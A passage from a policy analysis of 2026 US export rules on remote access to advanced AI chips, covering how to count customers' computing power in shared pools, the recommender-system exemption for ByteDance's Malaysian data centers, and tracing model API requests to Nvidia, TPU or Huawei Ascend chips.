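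BIS expects exporters to keep records of their customer checks, but these would show only who the customers are, not which chips they used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises data center operators to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers and to document their method. In a shared pool, that means either logging or limiting what customers use.

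### Three ways to count the same customer

Suppose a Chinese company can use any of 5,000 H100s in a shared pool in Malaysia and uses a tenth of that capacity on average. The company's aggregate TPP depends on what the operator counts.

| What the operator counts | Number of H100s | Aggregate TPP | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable capacity | 5,000 | 79.2 million | Contract, account limits and scheduler settings |
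| Peak use | 2,000 (assumed) | 31.7 million | Logs detailed enough to find the busiest moment |
| Average use | 500 | 7.9 million | Logs for the whole period |

The company's reachable capacity is far over the threshold, but its average use is well under it. Its peak use could be anywhere between the two. The peak is 7.9 million TPP if the company uses 500 chips around the clock, and 79.2 million if it uses all 5,000 for 2.4 hours a day. It crosses the threshold when it uses 758 chips at once, or about 15% of the pool.

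The peak also depends on the period over which the operator averages usage. A ten-second burst on 2,000 chips almost disappears in an hourly average. Batching makes the count even less certain. If every chip is processing a batch of 32 requests and one of them is the company's, the company is using all 5,000 chips at once. Counting whole chips gives 79.2 million TPP, while counting 1/32 of each gives 2.5 million.

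Average use is the best guide to how much computing the company does over a year. The company in this example does less than one that keeps 700 H100s busy full time, even though the other company is under the threshold by all three counts. But average use is a poor guide to how quickly the company could train a model if it suddenly used everything available to it. Reachable capacity is a better measure of that, and the operator doesn't need to know the company's past use to calculate it.

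### What "access" means

The rule's wording favors counting the capacity a customer can access over the share it uses. The National Law Review quotes the license requirement as applying to a data center that "is providing or will provide access to" more than 12 million aggregate TPP, and a customer can have access to a chip without using it. Jones Day likewise describes the trigger as "accessible computing power". Aggregate TPP is also a sum of peak ratings, with no adjustment for time or utilization.

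By contrast, BIS's test for chips exported "for" a Chinese company is whether that company is the exclusive or primary user. If BIS had wanted the new threshold to depend on use, it could have chosen similar words.

Other passages are less clear. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to data centers that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute", which sounds more like an amount delivered than a capacity. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes the requirement as applying to the computing power a data center provides, and doesn't mention access. But the preamble justifies the control by the level of computing power that "can be used" to train or run advanced models, which again suggests capacity.

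Taken literally, reachable capacity would cover far too much. A small Chinese firm with an ordinary API account might have its requests sent to any of 5,000 H100s, so it would count as having access to 79 million TPP even if it never used more than a fraction of one chip at a time. A more practical reading would count the most that a customer is allowed to use at once. The operator could limit the Chinese company to 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP, and let the scheduler place its jobs anywhere in the pool. It is unclear whether BIS would accept such a limit.

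The rule is also unclear on how to treat several restricted companies that share one pool. Adding them together is the more natural reading, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the point unresolved. If the operator counts reachable capacity, a second Chinese customer with access to the same 5,000 chips adds nothing to the total, because each chip counts only once. If it counts average use, each customer adds its own share. Peaks are harder to combine because customers may be busiest at different hours, so the sum of their separate peaks can exceed the most they ever used at once.

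Even the number of reachable chips can change during the day. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts traffic and adds or removes copies of models in different regions to match. *TokenScale* (2025) models a provider that keeps a fixed pool of GPU servers and assigns them to a service as needed. In such a pool, an operator could count either the servers currently assigned to the service or every server that the scheduler could assign to it.

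Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the method of adding up computing power a key issue for public comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted companies from those that serve everyone else. A separate pool of 757 H100s would stay just under the threshold by all three counts, as long as restricted companies had no access to other chips. An inspector could check the pool's size without reading usage logs, but would still have to confirm that the scheduler kept those companies' jobs inside it. But each pool would need its own spare capacity, which is the kind of waste Aegaeon was designed to reduce.

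### Pools with several kinds of chip

Only controlled chips count toward the threshold, and the H20s in Alibaba's trial are not controlled under 3A090. An H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the middle band begins. Its performance density is also low enough to keep it out of the band for smaller chips. (The US government began requiring a license to sell H20s to China in April 2025, but it did so by notifying Nvidia directly.)

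Xiang and colleagues tested Aegaeon on H800s, which the United States has controlled since October 2023, and on Nvidia's much weaker A10s. *ENOVA* (2024) notes that companies' GPU clusters often contain several types of GPU, and considers how to divide requests between copies of a model running on different types. Some requests may not need a GPU. *LLM-Mesh* (2025) proposes running small and medium-sized models on idle CPUs that have built-in circuits for AI arithmetic.

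Suppose a pool has 3,000 H100s and 2,000 H20s, and a Chinese company uses 1,000 chips on average. If all of them are H100s, it uses 15.8 million controlled TPP. If its jobs are spread evenly over the pool, it uses 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP. If the scheduler sends all its jobs to the H20s, it uses no controlled TPP. The company could be over or under the threshold with the same number of chip-hours, and only a log that records chip types would show which. Reachable capacity is easier to calculate, because the 3,000 H100s have 47.5 million TPP wherever the jobs run.

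The operator can't work out the mix from the number of tokens either. An H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's TPP but reads its memory slightly faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model generates text. A provider might sensibly use H100s to process prompts and H20s to generate answers, so every request would use both.

The operator of a mixed pool has a practical reason to track chip types. *ENOVA* points out that without a plan for routing requests, the stronger GPUs may sit partly idle while the weaker ones give customers poor service. Software that already routes requests by chip type could also keep a restricted company's jobs on the H20s. To prove later that the jobs stayed there, the operator would need the scheduler's logs as well as its settings, because a scheduler may send jobs to other chips when the usual ones are full or out of service.

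## ByteDance in Johor: telling a recommender system from a generative model

In its November 2026 rule, BIS exempts computing power that a data center provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The exemption depends on what customers are computing, which an operator may not know even with perfect scheduler logs. ByteDance, the Chinese group behind TikTok, probably has the most to gain. It runs some of the world's largest recommenders, but also chatbots and video generators, which the exemption doesn't cover.

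### What the exemption requires

The exemption covers tools that rank, filter or suggest the goods, services or content a business offers its users, based on the users' behavior, their past transactions or the items' attributes. Holland & Knight quotes the definition as requiring a tool to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this. According to Katten, a system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content does not qualify.

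To use the exemption, the chip supplier has to file an online report with BIS. Katten says the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the supplier's checks. Katten doesn't list a log of the jobs, so BIS may learn only what the customer told the data center and the data center passed on to the supplier.

The law firms describe the scope of the exemption slightly differently. WilmerHale says the data center must provide computing power only for a recommender. Holland & Knight and Katten apply the test to the computing power rather than the data center. On their reading, ByteDance could have an exempt recommender cluster of any size and, in the same building, up to 12 million TPP (about 333 B200s) for other work. On WilmerHale's reading, the whole building might lose its exemption if it ran a single chatbot. Katten also points out that the preamble seems to contradict the exemption,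 because it lets operators serving recommenders continue for 90 days but then requires them to have a license.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, welcomed the rule as a whole in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. But ChinaTalk later quoted him warning that the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS applied it broadly. ChinaTalk adds that interpreting and verifying the wording is entirely up to BIS.

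### ByteDance's data centers abroad

A broad reading would matter most in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk estimated from the research group Epoch AI's data that three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, a Singapore company, runs the two largest.

DayOne filed for a US stock market listing in October 2026. Its prospectus attributes 69.2% of its revenue in the first half of the year to one unnamed technology company with a leading short-form video platform, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. The technology news outlet The Information did too, according to the DoNews article *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026). The 69.2% is a share of DayOne's worldwide revenue, but 87% of that revenue came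 from Malaysia, so this customer's business there must account for at least 56% of the worldwide total.

杨 also reports that ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland by September 2026, for its video and e-commerce businesses. This description doesn't settle whether the exemption applies, because a video business may need computers to recommend, compress or generate clips.

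DayOne would have difficulty telling which kind of model ByteDance runs, because it supplies space, power and cooling while its customers install their own servers. ByteDance can't normally own controlled chips there, because the US requires a license to ship them to a Chinese company anywhere. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. A third company may therefore own the servers, rent them to ByteDance and hold any logs.

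The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes ByteDance's plan to rent about 36,000 B200s from Aolani Cloud. Aolani has rented H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance wanted the new chips for AI research and to meet its customers' growing demand for AI. A cluster used for products such as its chatbot Dola and video generator Seedance would not qualify for the exemption, and this one would be about 108 times the threshold. After BIS published the rule, banks stopped work on a $480 million loan for Aolani to buy Nvidia processors for a ByteDance site in Malaysia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok*.

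In Norway, ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. The British company Nscale, which operates the chips, got 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Nscale's filings for a US listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

Even a genuine recommender can need a license for other reasons. Veja points this out about a data center that ByteDance plans in the Brazilian state of Ceará, since BIS separately requires a license to ship controlled chips to Brazil, as it does for Malaysia. In Johor, the exemption therefore matters most for chips already installed and for American cloud companies, which don't need the country-based license. One of these companies, Oracle, is DayOne's second-largest customer.

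### How the two jobs differ on a chip

A conventional recommender keeps most of its weights in embedding tables. A table might have a row for every video, with perhaps 128 learned numbers in each row. To rank videos for a user, the system looks up the rows for the user, the videos they recently watched and the candidates it might show next. It combines these rows and passes the result through a fairly small neural network, which gives each candidate a score.

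Looking up and adding rows takes a lot of reading and very little arithmetic. If the numbers are 16 bits each, the chip does one addition for every two bytes it reads. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, which allows about 1.7 trillion additions per second, less than 0.2% of its peak arithmetic speed.

A large language model spends most of its time multiplying big matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations but moves only about 100 million bytes, which is about 1,400 operations per byte. An H100 reaches its peak speed at roughly 300 operations per byte, so its arithmetic units limit how fast this multiplication runs. The same is typically true of training a language model and of processing a prompt.

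When a chatbot writes its answer, however, the chip keeps rereading the model's weights. With a batch of 32 requests, it does about 32 operations per byte and reaches about a tenth of its peak arithmetic speed. A provider therefore can't identify a recommender from high memory traffic and low arithmetic alone. The chatbot reads long blocks of weights in sequence, while a recommender fetches short rows from scattered places, but a provider would need detailed hardware counters to see this difference.

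Other signals have similar weaknesses:

| Signal | Conventional recommender | Large language model | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | In training, every chip exchanges rows with many others | In training, chips combine their results at regular intervals | Language models that send each token to a few specialized parts ("experts") also exchange data among many chips |
| Power draw | Often well below the chip's limit; when serving, follows users' daily habits | In training, near the limit, with sharp dips while chips exchange results | Operators smooth out the dips; a chatbot also follows users' habits |
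| Job length | Training may continue for as long as the app exists | Training lasts weeks or months; serving has no fixed end | A long job could be either |

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a ByteDance paper, describes a system that keeps training a recommender on users' latest actions while it serves them. On a cluster running such a system, neither training nor serving has a clear end.

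### Recommenders that resemble language models

These differences are shrinking because recommender developers have borrowed designs from language models. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta (2024) modified the transformer, the standard design for language models, and trained it to predict a user's next action from the sequence of past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. Their largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved on the existing system by 12.4% in a live test. Quality kept rising with training computation, up to about the amount used for GPT-3, so Meta had a reason to train recommenders on the scale of language models.

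Kuaishou, a rival of ByteDance in short videos, went further by generating recommendations instead of scoring a list of candidates. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes a model that gives each video a short code made of tokens, then generates the code of the next video to show, one token at a time. Kuaishou's older ranking model used 4.6% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed in training and 11.2% in serving. OneRec used 23.7% and 28.8%, which Zhou and colleagues considered close to what language models achieve. OneRec handled a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main apps.

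*RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance replaced many small, irregular calculations in the ranking model for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, with large matrix multiplications that suit a GPU. This raised utilization from 4.5% to 45%. Training runs for large language models often achieve about 40%, so a provider that treated heavy arithmetic as a sign of generative AI would flag ByteDance's recommender.

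OneRec and RankMixer probably both fit BIS's definition. OneRec is generative in the technical sense, but its output is the code of an existing video. *OneRec-Think* (2025), a later Kuaishou system, is a harder case because it generates written reasoning about a user before it recommends anything. The exclusion for systems that generate text, read strictly, would cover it even if no user saw the reasoning. A company could also use a language model to write descriptions of millions of videos and feed them to a conventional recommender. The finished product would only rank videos, but part of the computing would have gone into generating text.

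### Classifying jobs without reading them

Computer scientists have tested whether GPU sensor readings can reveal what kind of job is running. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published readings from more than 3,000 labeled jobs on a university cluster with Nvidia V100s. The readings came from seven GPU sensors, including those for utilization, memory use, temperature and power. The task was to use about a minute of readings to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. These included several image recognition networks, the language model BERT and networks that predict molecular properties. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss and colleagues identified the right network more than 95% of the time, about five percentage points better than earlier attempts.

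Power use alone can also be enough to identify a program. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) monitored the electricity use of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and looked for particular scientific programs. They detected up to 95% of the runs, even when other programs added noise.

These results are encouraging for a provider that wants to recognize familiar jobs, but they are weaker evidence about Johor. None of the 26 networks at MIT was a recommender, and all were far smaller than current language models. The users weren't trying to hide anything. The classifier was also trained on examples of every network it had to identify, whereas ByteDance could write a new recommender unlike any of them.

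Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to regulation in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that cloud providers keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and help governments enforce rules. To tell AI training from other work, providers would use data they often already have, such as the number of chips, their utilization and the traffic between them. The paper doesn't test a classifier. It focuses mainly on very large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks and are easier to identify than ByteDance's mix of jobs. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a customer might disguise its work.

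A signal can also disappear without anyone trying to deceive. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that tens of thousands of GPUs training one model all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results. The resulting power swings can damage the grid. The paper's remedies include batteries, power controls in the chips and software that gives the GPUs extra work during the low-power phases. An operator that adopts these to protect the grid also removes one of the clearest outward signs of a large training run.

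### Could anyone establish "exclusively"?

Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs a day, 990 recommender and ten generative, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. The classifier will catch nine or ten of the generative jobs. It will also flag about 50 of the recommender jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. Watching each job for longer would help if the errors were random, but the classifier may keep flagging a recommender that is built like a language model.

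The forbidden part can also be tiny. 334 B200s are enough to exceed the threshold, and if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, together they need less than 0.7 megawatts. That is under 0.1% of the 838 megawatts that ByteDance reportedly booked, so DayOne could not find it on an electricity meter for the whole site. Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, reported by The Vanguard USA, would help count the chips but would not show which kind of model they were running.

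A cluster can also change jobs overnight, so an inspector who visits during the day might see only the recommender. Fewer people watch videos at four in the morning, which leaves recommender chips idle. Suppose ByteDance had 36,000 B200s and trained a language model on them for eight hours a night at 40% utilization. The cluster would perform about 9 × 10²³ operations each night and would reach 10²⁶, the Biden administration's threshold for a large training run, in about 107 nights. Switching would be easy because the training state of a 100-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 1.6 terabytes, which such a cluster could save every morning and reload every evening.

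Each evening's switch would be a change of use that may need a license, but the supplier's report would not show it. Only continuous records covering every chip could, and the chip owner would have to keep them because ByteDance has an interest in what they show.

Other records could make those logs more convincing. A recommender's requests should rise and fall with the number of people using the app. Its replies are short lists of items, while a video generator sends out millions of bytes per clip, and encryption doesn't hide the difference in size. Comparing sizes is much less useful for detecting a chatbot, whose replies are also short, or training, which may send nothing out until it ends. The chip owner could also allow only approved programs to run. But someone would first have to examine those programs, and the general-purpose software used to train a recommender can also train a language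 model.

Usage data are therefore better for detecting a large breach than for proving there was none. They also reveal little about the other half of the definition, "exclusively designed". An inspector would need the source code and design documents to determine what the developers built the system to do. If BIS doesn't want to rely on the customer's word, it could require a separate cluster for recommenders, with complete logs and a right to inspect any job that looks out of place.

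### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

Chip type and chip-hours reveal little beyond the size of a customer's business, and the provider already needs them for billing. Second-by-second readings from the hardware are more sensitive, because if a minute of readings can identify a neural network, as in the MIT experiment, it can also give away a trade secret. The cloud provider may be a competitor, and ByteDance would have good reason to object if its readings went to a foreign government. Honest customers with no connection to China might share the same servers and come under the same monitoring.

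An inspector would learn more from reading the job itself, but this is unusually intrusive for a recommender because the inputs are records of what individual people watched, skipped and bought. For TikTok, that means hundreds of millions of people, most of them outside both the United States and China. The inspector could tell a ranking model from a chatbot without seeing users' names, but viewing histories can identify people even without names.

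The chip owner could limit the damage by running the classifier itself, deleting the detailed readings after a short time and sending BIS only the totals and the flagged jobs. Someone would still have to inspect the flagged jobs to find out which alarms were real. At the error rate assumed above, in about five out of six inspections they would be looking at an ordinary recommender job that contains people's viewing histories.

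## Claude and DeepSeek: model services that run on several kinds of chip

A company that pays to use a model API knows what its job is but may not know which chips run it, because the provider can run one request on one make of chip and the next on another. This differs from the Johor case, where the owner of the chips may not know what its customer is computing. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have published details of how they serve one model on several makes of chip.

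### How a request to Claude reaches a chip

In August 2025, more and more users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the company's serving systems, and also describes those systems. Anthropic ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which gave it more capacity in more places. Customers could reach the models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

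When a request arrives, a load balancer (software that spreads traffic over servers) sends it to a pool of servers that run the right model. Pools can differ in their settings as well as their chips. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic had ordinary servers and others configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. Its routing is also "sticky", which means follow-up messages in a conversation usually go to the server that handled the first one. Messages in the same conversation therefore probably run on the same chips, though a separate conversation may well run on different ones.

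Each make of chip needs its own version of the serving software. Anthropic applies what it calls "strict equivalence standards" to these versions, so that customers get answers of the same quality from all of them. Otherwise, an application tested on one chip could behave differently on another, and Anthropic would have trouble moving traffic when one pool of chips filled up. The wording of answers can still vary, since Claude chooses its words partly at random. But the closer Anthropic gets to equal quality, the less a customer can learn about the chip from the answers.

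A customer may be able to tell whether the chip is controlled without knowing its make. The H100, TPU v5p and Trainium2 are all controlled, so a request to Claude runs on a controlled chip wherever the load balancer sends it, unless Anthropic relies on much older or smaller chips.

### Three faults and how long they lasted

| Fault | Hardware | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer sent short Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long prompts | Not specific to one make | August 5 | September 4 |
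| Wrong setting made wildly unlikely tokens probable | TPUs | August 25 | September 2 |
| Compiler error made the software lose the most probable token | TPUs | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Sticky routing affected some of them more severely, because their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

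The second fault could put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. To a customer who saw this in late August, it would have looked like an odd mistake by the model. After Anthropic published its explanation, the customer could conclude that the answer probably came from a TPU.

The third fault was the hardest to find. To choose the next token, the software calculates a probability for every candidate, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to, say, 99%, and picks one of these at random. Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips or more, so the software has to compare probabilities held on different chips. It calculated them as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the TPU, changed some steps to 32 bits to save time. Both 0.4123 and 0.4127 round to about 0.4121 in the 16-bit format, while in 32 bits the second is larger.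 Two parts of the software could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the candidates.

Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a separate error in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

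The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

This is good evidence that even a provider can struggle to trace a bad answer to a fault in one kind of hardware, but not that Anthropic couldn't tell which servers it had used. Anthropic must have had fairly detailed routing records, at least in aggregate, because in mid-September it could still state the share of requests misrouted during a single hour in August, and put the share on Vertex AI at less than 0.0004%.

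Neither TPU fault affected Vertex AI, although Google makes the TPU and runs Vertex AI. Google may have served Claude there on other chips, or on TPUs with different software. A customer therefore can't infer which chip it is using from the cloud provider's name.

Anthropic has added hardware since. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses AMD's MI355X GPUs, and AMD (2026) announced in July that it would supply the company with up to two gigawatts of its newer MI450s, starting in the first half of 2027. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) followed in August. Customers can also buy Claude through Microsoft's Foundry now, and Anthropic writes that it matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. A customer whose contract and code haven't changed since 2025 may therefore be using different chips.

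### DeepSeek on Ascend and on a chip it did not name

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its model V4.1 Flash, along with measurements from live traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial traffic for the model. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, and the system reused cached work for most of that input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

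HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that DeepSeek also gave figures for a competing chip that served the same model at the same busy time. That chip started producing output after 205 milliseconds, at about 239 tokens per second. DeepSeek didn't name it, but people in the industry generally take it to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Requests for V4.1 Flash that afternoon therefore ran on at least two kinds of chip under one model name.

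Customers couldn't have told from the bill which chip they were using. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek applied the same prices to both chips when it estimated their revenue, and that an Ascend earned about 37% as much per hour as the other chip. The Ascend earned less because it produced fewer tokens.

DeepSeek has published the code that runs its model on each chip. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that the documentation lists Nvidia's SM100 design (the data center version of Blackwell) and the Ascend 950 as supported hardware. But DeepSeek has kept its load-balancing code private because it is closely tied to the company's own infrastructure, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. The published code is good evidence of which chips can run the model, but finding out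 which chip handled a particular request would still require DeepSeek's logs.

### The US warning about Ascend chips

The Ascend 950 meets the criteria for a controlled chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists its speed as 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000 if the figure is for dense operations. The legal problem differs from that of Nvidia's B200, which companies can buy lawfully in many countries, because BIS presumes that somebody broke US law in making the Ascend.

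According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), Huawei probably designed its advanced chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology, so the EAR apply to them even though they were never in the United States. Huawei would probably have needed one license to send the designs to the factory and another to get the finished chips back. If it had no licenses, each chip is the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows of a violation connected with an item from selling, buying, financing, storing, servicing or using it, among other things.

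"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS published the guidance partly to create that awareness. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, compares the guidance to the lists of aircraft that BIS published after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Once a plane was listed, a mechanic who worked on it would have had difficulty denying knowledge that it had probably entered Russia illegally.

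BIS names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but calls the list illustrative. Its reasoning extends to any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 criteria, which would include the 950. Before using one, a company should confirm with its supplier that the necessary licenses exist. BIS makes an exception only for people who obtain a chip to test what it can do.

The Japan Times reports that the Commerce Department's announcement originally said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. The department later changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. China's commerce ministry replied that the revision had not changed the substance, according to CGTN (2025).

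The ministry was right about the guidance's geographic reach. BIS still addresses it to companies "in the United States and abroad", and Crowell & Moring also read it as covering non-US persons. But the new wording does make a legal difference, because a presumption lets a company show that its chip has the right licenses, which a flat statement that all use is illegal does not. In practice, few Ascend users could obtain the documents for the chip's manufacture.

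### Does calling a service count as using the chip?

BIS does not say in the guidance whether someone who sends text to a model "uses" the chip that runs it. The question matters to foreign companies because Huawei sells both machines and tokens. Its Atlas 950 cluster service became available worldwide at the end of November 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei's Latest AI Cluster Service Open For Global Consumers*. A customer that rents such a cluster and runs its own program on it is using the chips in any ordinary sense.

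Customers who pay by the token deal much less directly with the hardware. In *Huawei Cloud Introduces Token Service in Asia Pacific* (2026), a press release carried by Malay Mail, Huawei offers DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models by the token and promises that customers won't have to worry "about the underlying infrastructure". A customer who relies on that promise may never think about which chip runs the model.

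This arguably counts as "use" because the chip does a calculation at the customer's request and for the customer's benefit. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that BIS officials also read the prohibition broadly, telling industry groups that most activities connected with such a chip raise the issue. Their examples included supplying a part for somebody else's Ascend server and updating software that supports the chip, which they would treat as servicing it. By that reasoning, sending a prompt to the chip could plausibly count as using it.

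But Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear even for those examples. An API customer has a better defense than a parts supplier because it doesn't choose, hold or operate the chip and may not know the chip exists. For its controls on technology, BIS defines "use" as operating, installing, maintaining and repairing an item, which the host does rather than the customer. BIS's 2009 opinion also treated computing capacity as a service separate from the hardware, but that opinion was about exporting, and General Prohibition 10 covers much more.

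On balance, the more natural reading is that the host uses the chip and the customer uses the host's service. A company with business in the United States might still not want to be the test case, especially if it calls DeepSeek directly and has read the December announcement. Suppose that DeepSeek sends a share p of conversations to Ascend chips and routes each one independently. The chance that a customer with n conversations has reached an Ascend at least once is:

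1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, a customer with 50 conversations has a 99.5% chance of having reached an Ascend at least once, but might be unable to tell which answers came from one.

The November 2026 rule does not put the customer in this position, because its license duty falls on the shipper or the operator.

### One application and three hosts

Tracing a workload to its chips takes more steps when the model's developer doesn't run it. Anyone can download an open model's weights and serve the model, so several companies often sell access to the same one. Routing platforms such as OpenRouter give programmers a single connection to many models and hosts. HK01 cites OpenRouter's count of 252 trillion tokens for the last full week of November 2026, about two thirds of them from Chinese models.

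A hypothetical Danish company has an application that summarizes contracts. It requests V4.1 Flash through a routing platform, which chooses the cheapest host with free capacity. The first host owns B200s in Frankfurt. The second is an American company that rents AMD MI325Xs from a cloud provider. The third runs Ascend 950s in the Chinese port of Shantou, where Huawei and its partners have in fact opened a cluster for foreign customers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes the business there as exporting tokens, meaning that foreign users' data comes in through undersea cables and only the model's output goes back. On a typical day in this example, the Frankfurt host handles 7,000 of the Danish company's requests, the American host 2,500 and the Shantou host 500.

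| Party | What it knows about the chip | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the application | Nothing | Nothing |
| Danish company | Model and token count; the host's name if the platform reports it | A list of permitted hosts or regions |
| Routing platform | Which host took each request; chip type only if the host discloses it | A rule that hosts must declare their chips |
| Frankfurt host | Its purchase records, and which server took the request if it keeps the logs | A signed statement of chip types |
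| American host | The type of chip it rents | Its rental contract and request logs |
| Cloud provider behind the American host | The exact machines, but only the American host's name as customer | An inventory for the same period |
| Shantou host | Its own chips and logs | The same records as Frankfurt, though a foreign inspector could hardly check them |

The Danish company can improve its position through its contracts. It could restrict the platform to the Frankfurt host, even when that host is busy. It could also require the host to name its chips, give notice before changing them, keep request logs for a year and let an auditor compare those logs with the purchase records. The same terms would have to cover any capacity the host buys from others. All this costs money, and the platform and the host may both refuse to negotiate with a small customer.

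Restricting requests to the European Union is much easier, and some platforms may offer it as a setting. This would rule out Shantou, but it wouldn't control which chip handles the requests. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that Huawei has planned to sell Ascend systems in Europe too. Tom's Hardware later reported that Huawei would supply only limited quantities outside China because it couldn't meet demand at home. An Ascend in a European data center is therefore unlikely for now, but still possible.

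Only a company that controls whole machines can know which chips they use. If the Frankfurt host secretly buys tokens from someone else at busy times, it knows no more about the chip that produced them than the Danish company does. If it deletes its logs, an auditor can confirm which chips it owns but not which ones it used. If it lies, the Danish company would have to identify the chip from the answers, which is difficult.

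The Frankfurt host sees only the routing platform's account. If the application belonged to the Danish subsidiary of a Chinese group, the host would need the platform's customer list to count the subsidiary's access toward the 12 million TPP.

### Actual use, possible use and necessity

Someone who asks whether the Danish application depends on controlled chips could mean three different things.

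Actual use means that a controlled chip has processed at least one of the application's requests. Showing this normally requires the platform's log, the host's log and an inventory. Here the company does not need the logs. All three hosts use only chips with a TPP above 4,800, so every request must have run on a controlled chip. To learn whether a particular request ran on an Ascend, the company would need at least the platform's log. If the platform added a host with uncontrolled H20s, the company would need that log even to show that a given request ran on a controlled chip.

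Possible use depends on the settings. As long as the platform is allowed to send requests to Shantou, the application can reach an Ascend chip, even in a month when it never does. Blocking Shantou removes that possibility only from then on. The contract and the list of permitted hosts are enough to establish possible use, so it is the easiest of the three to check, but it is also the least informative.

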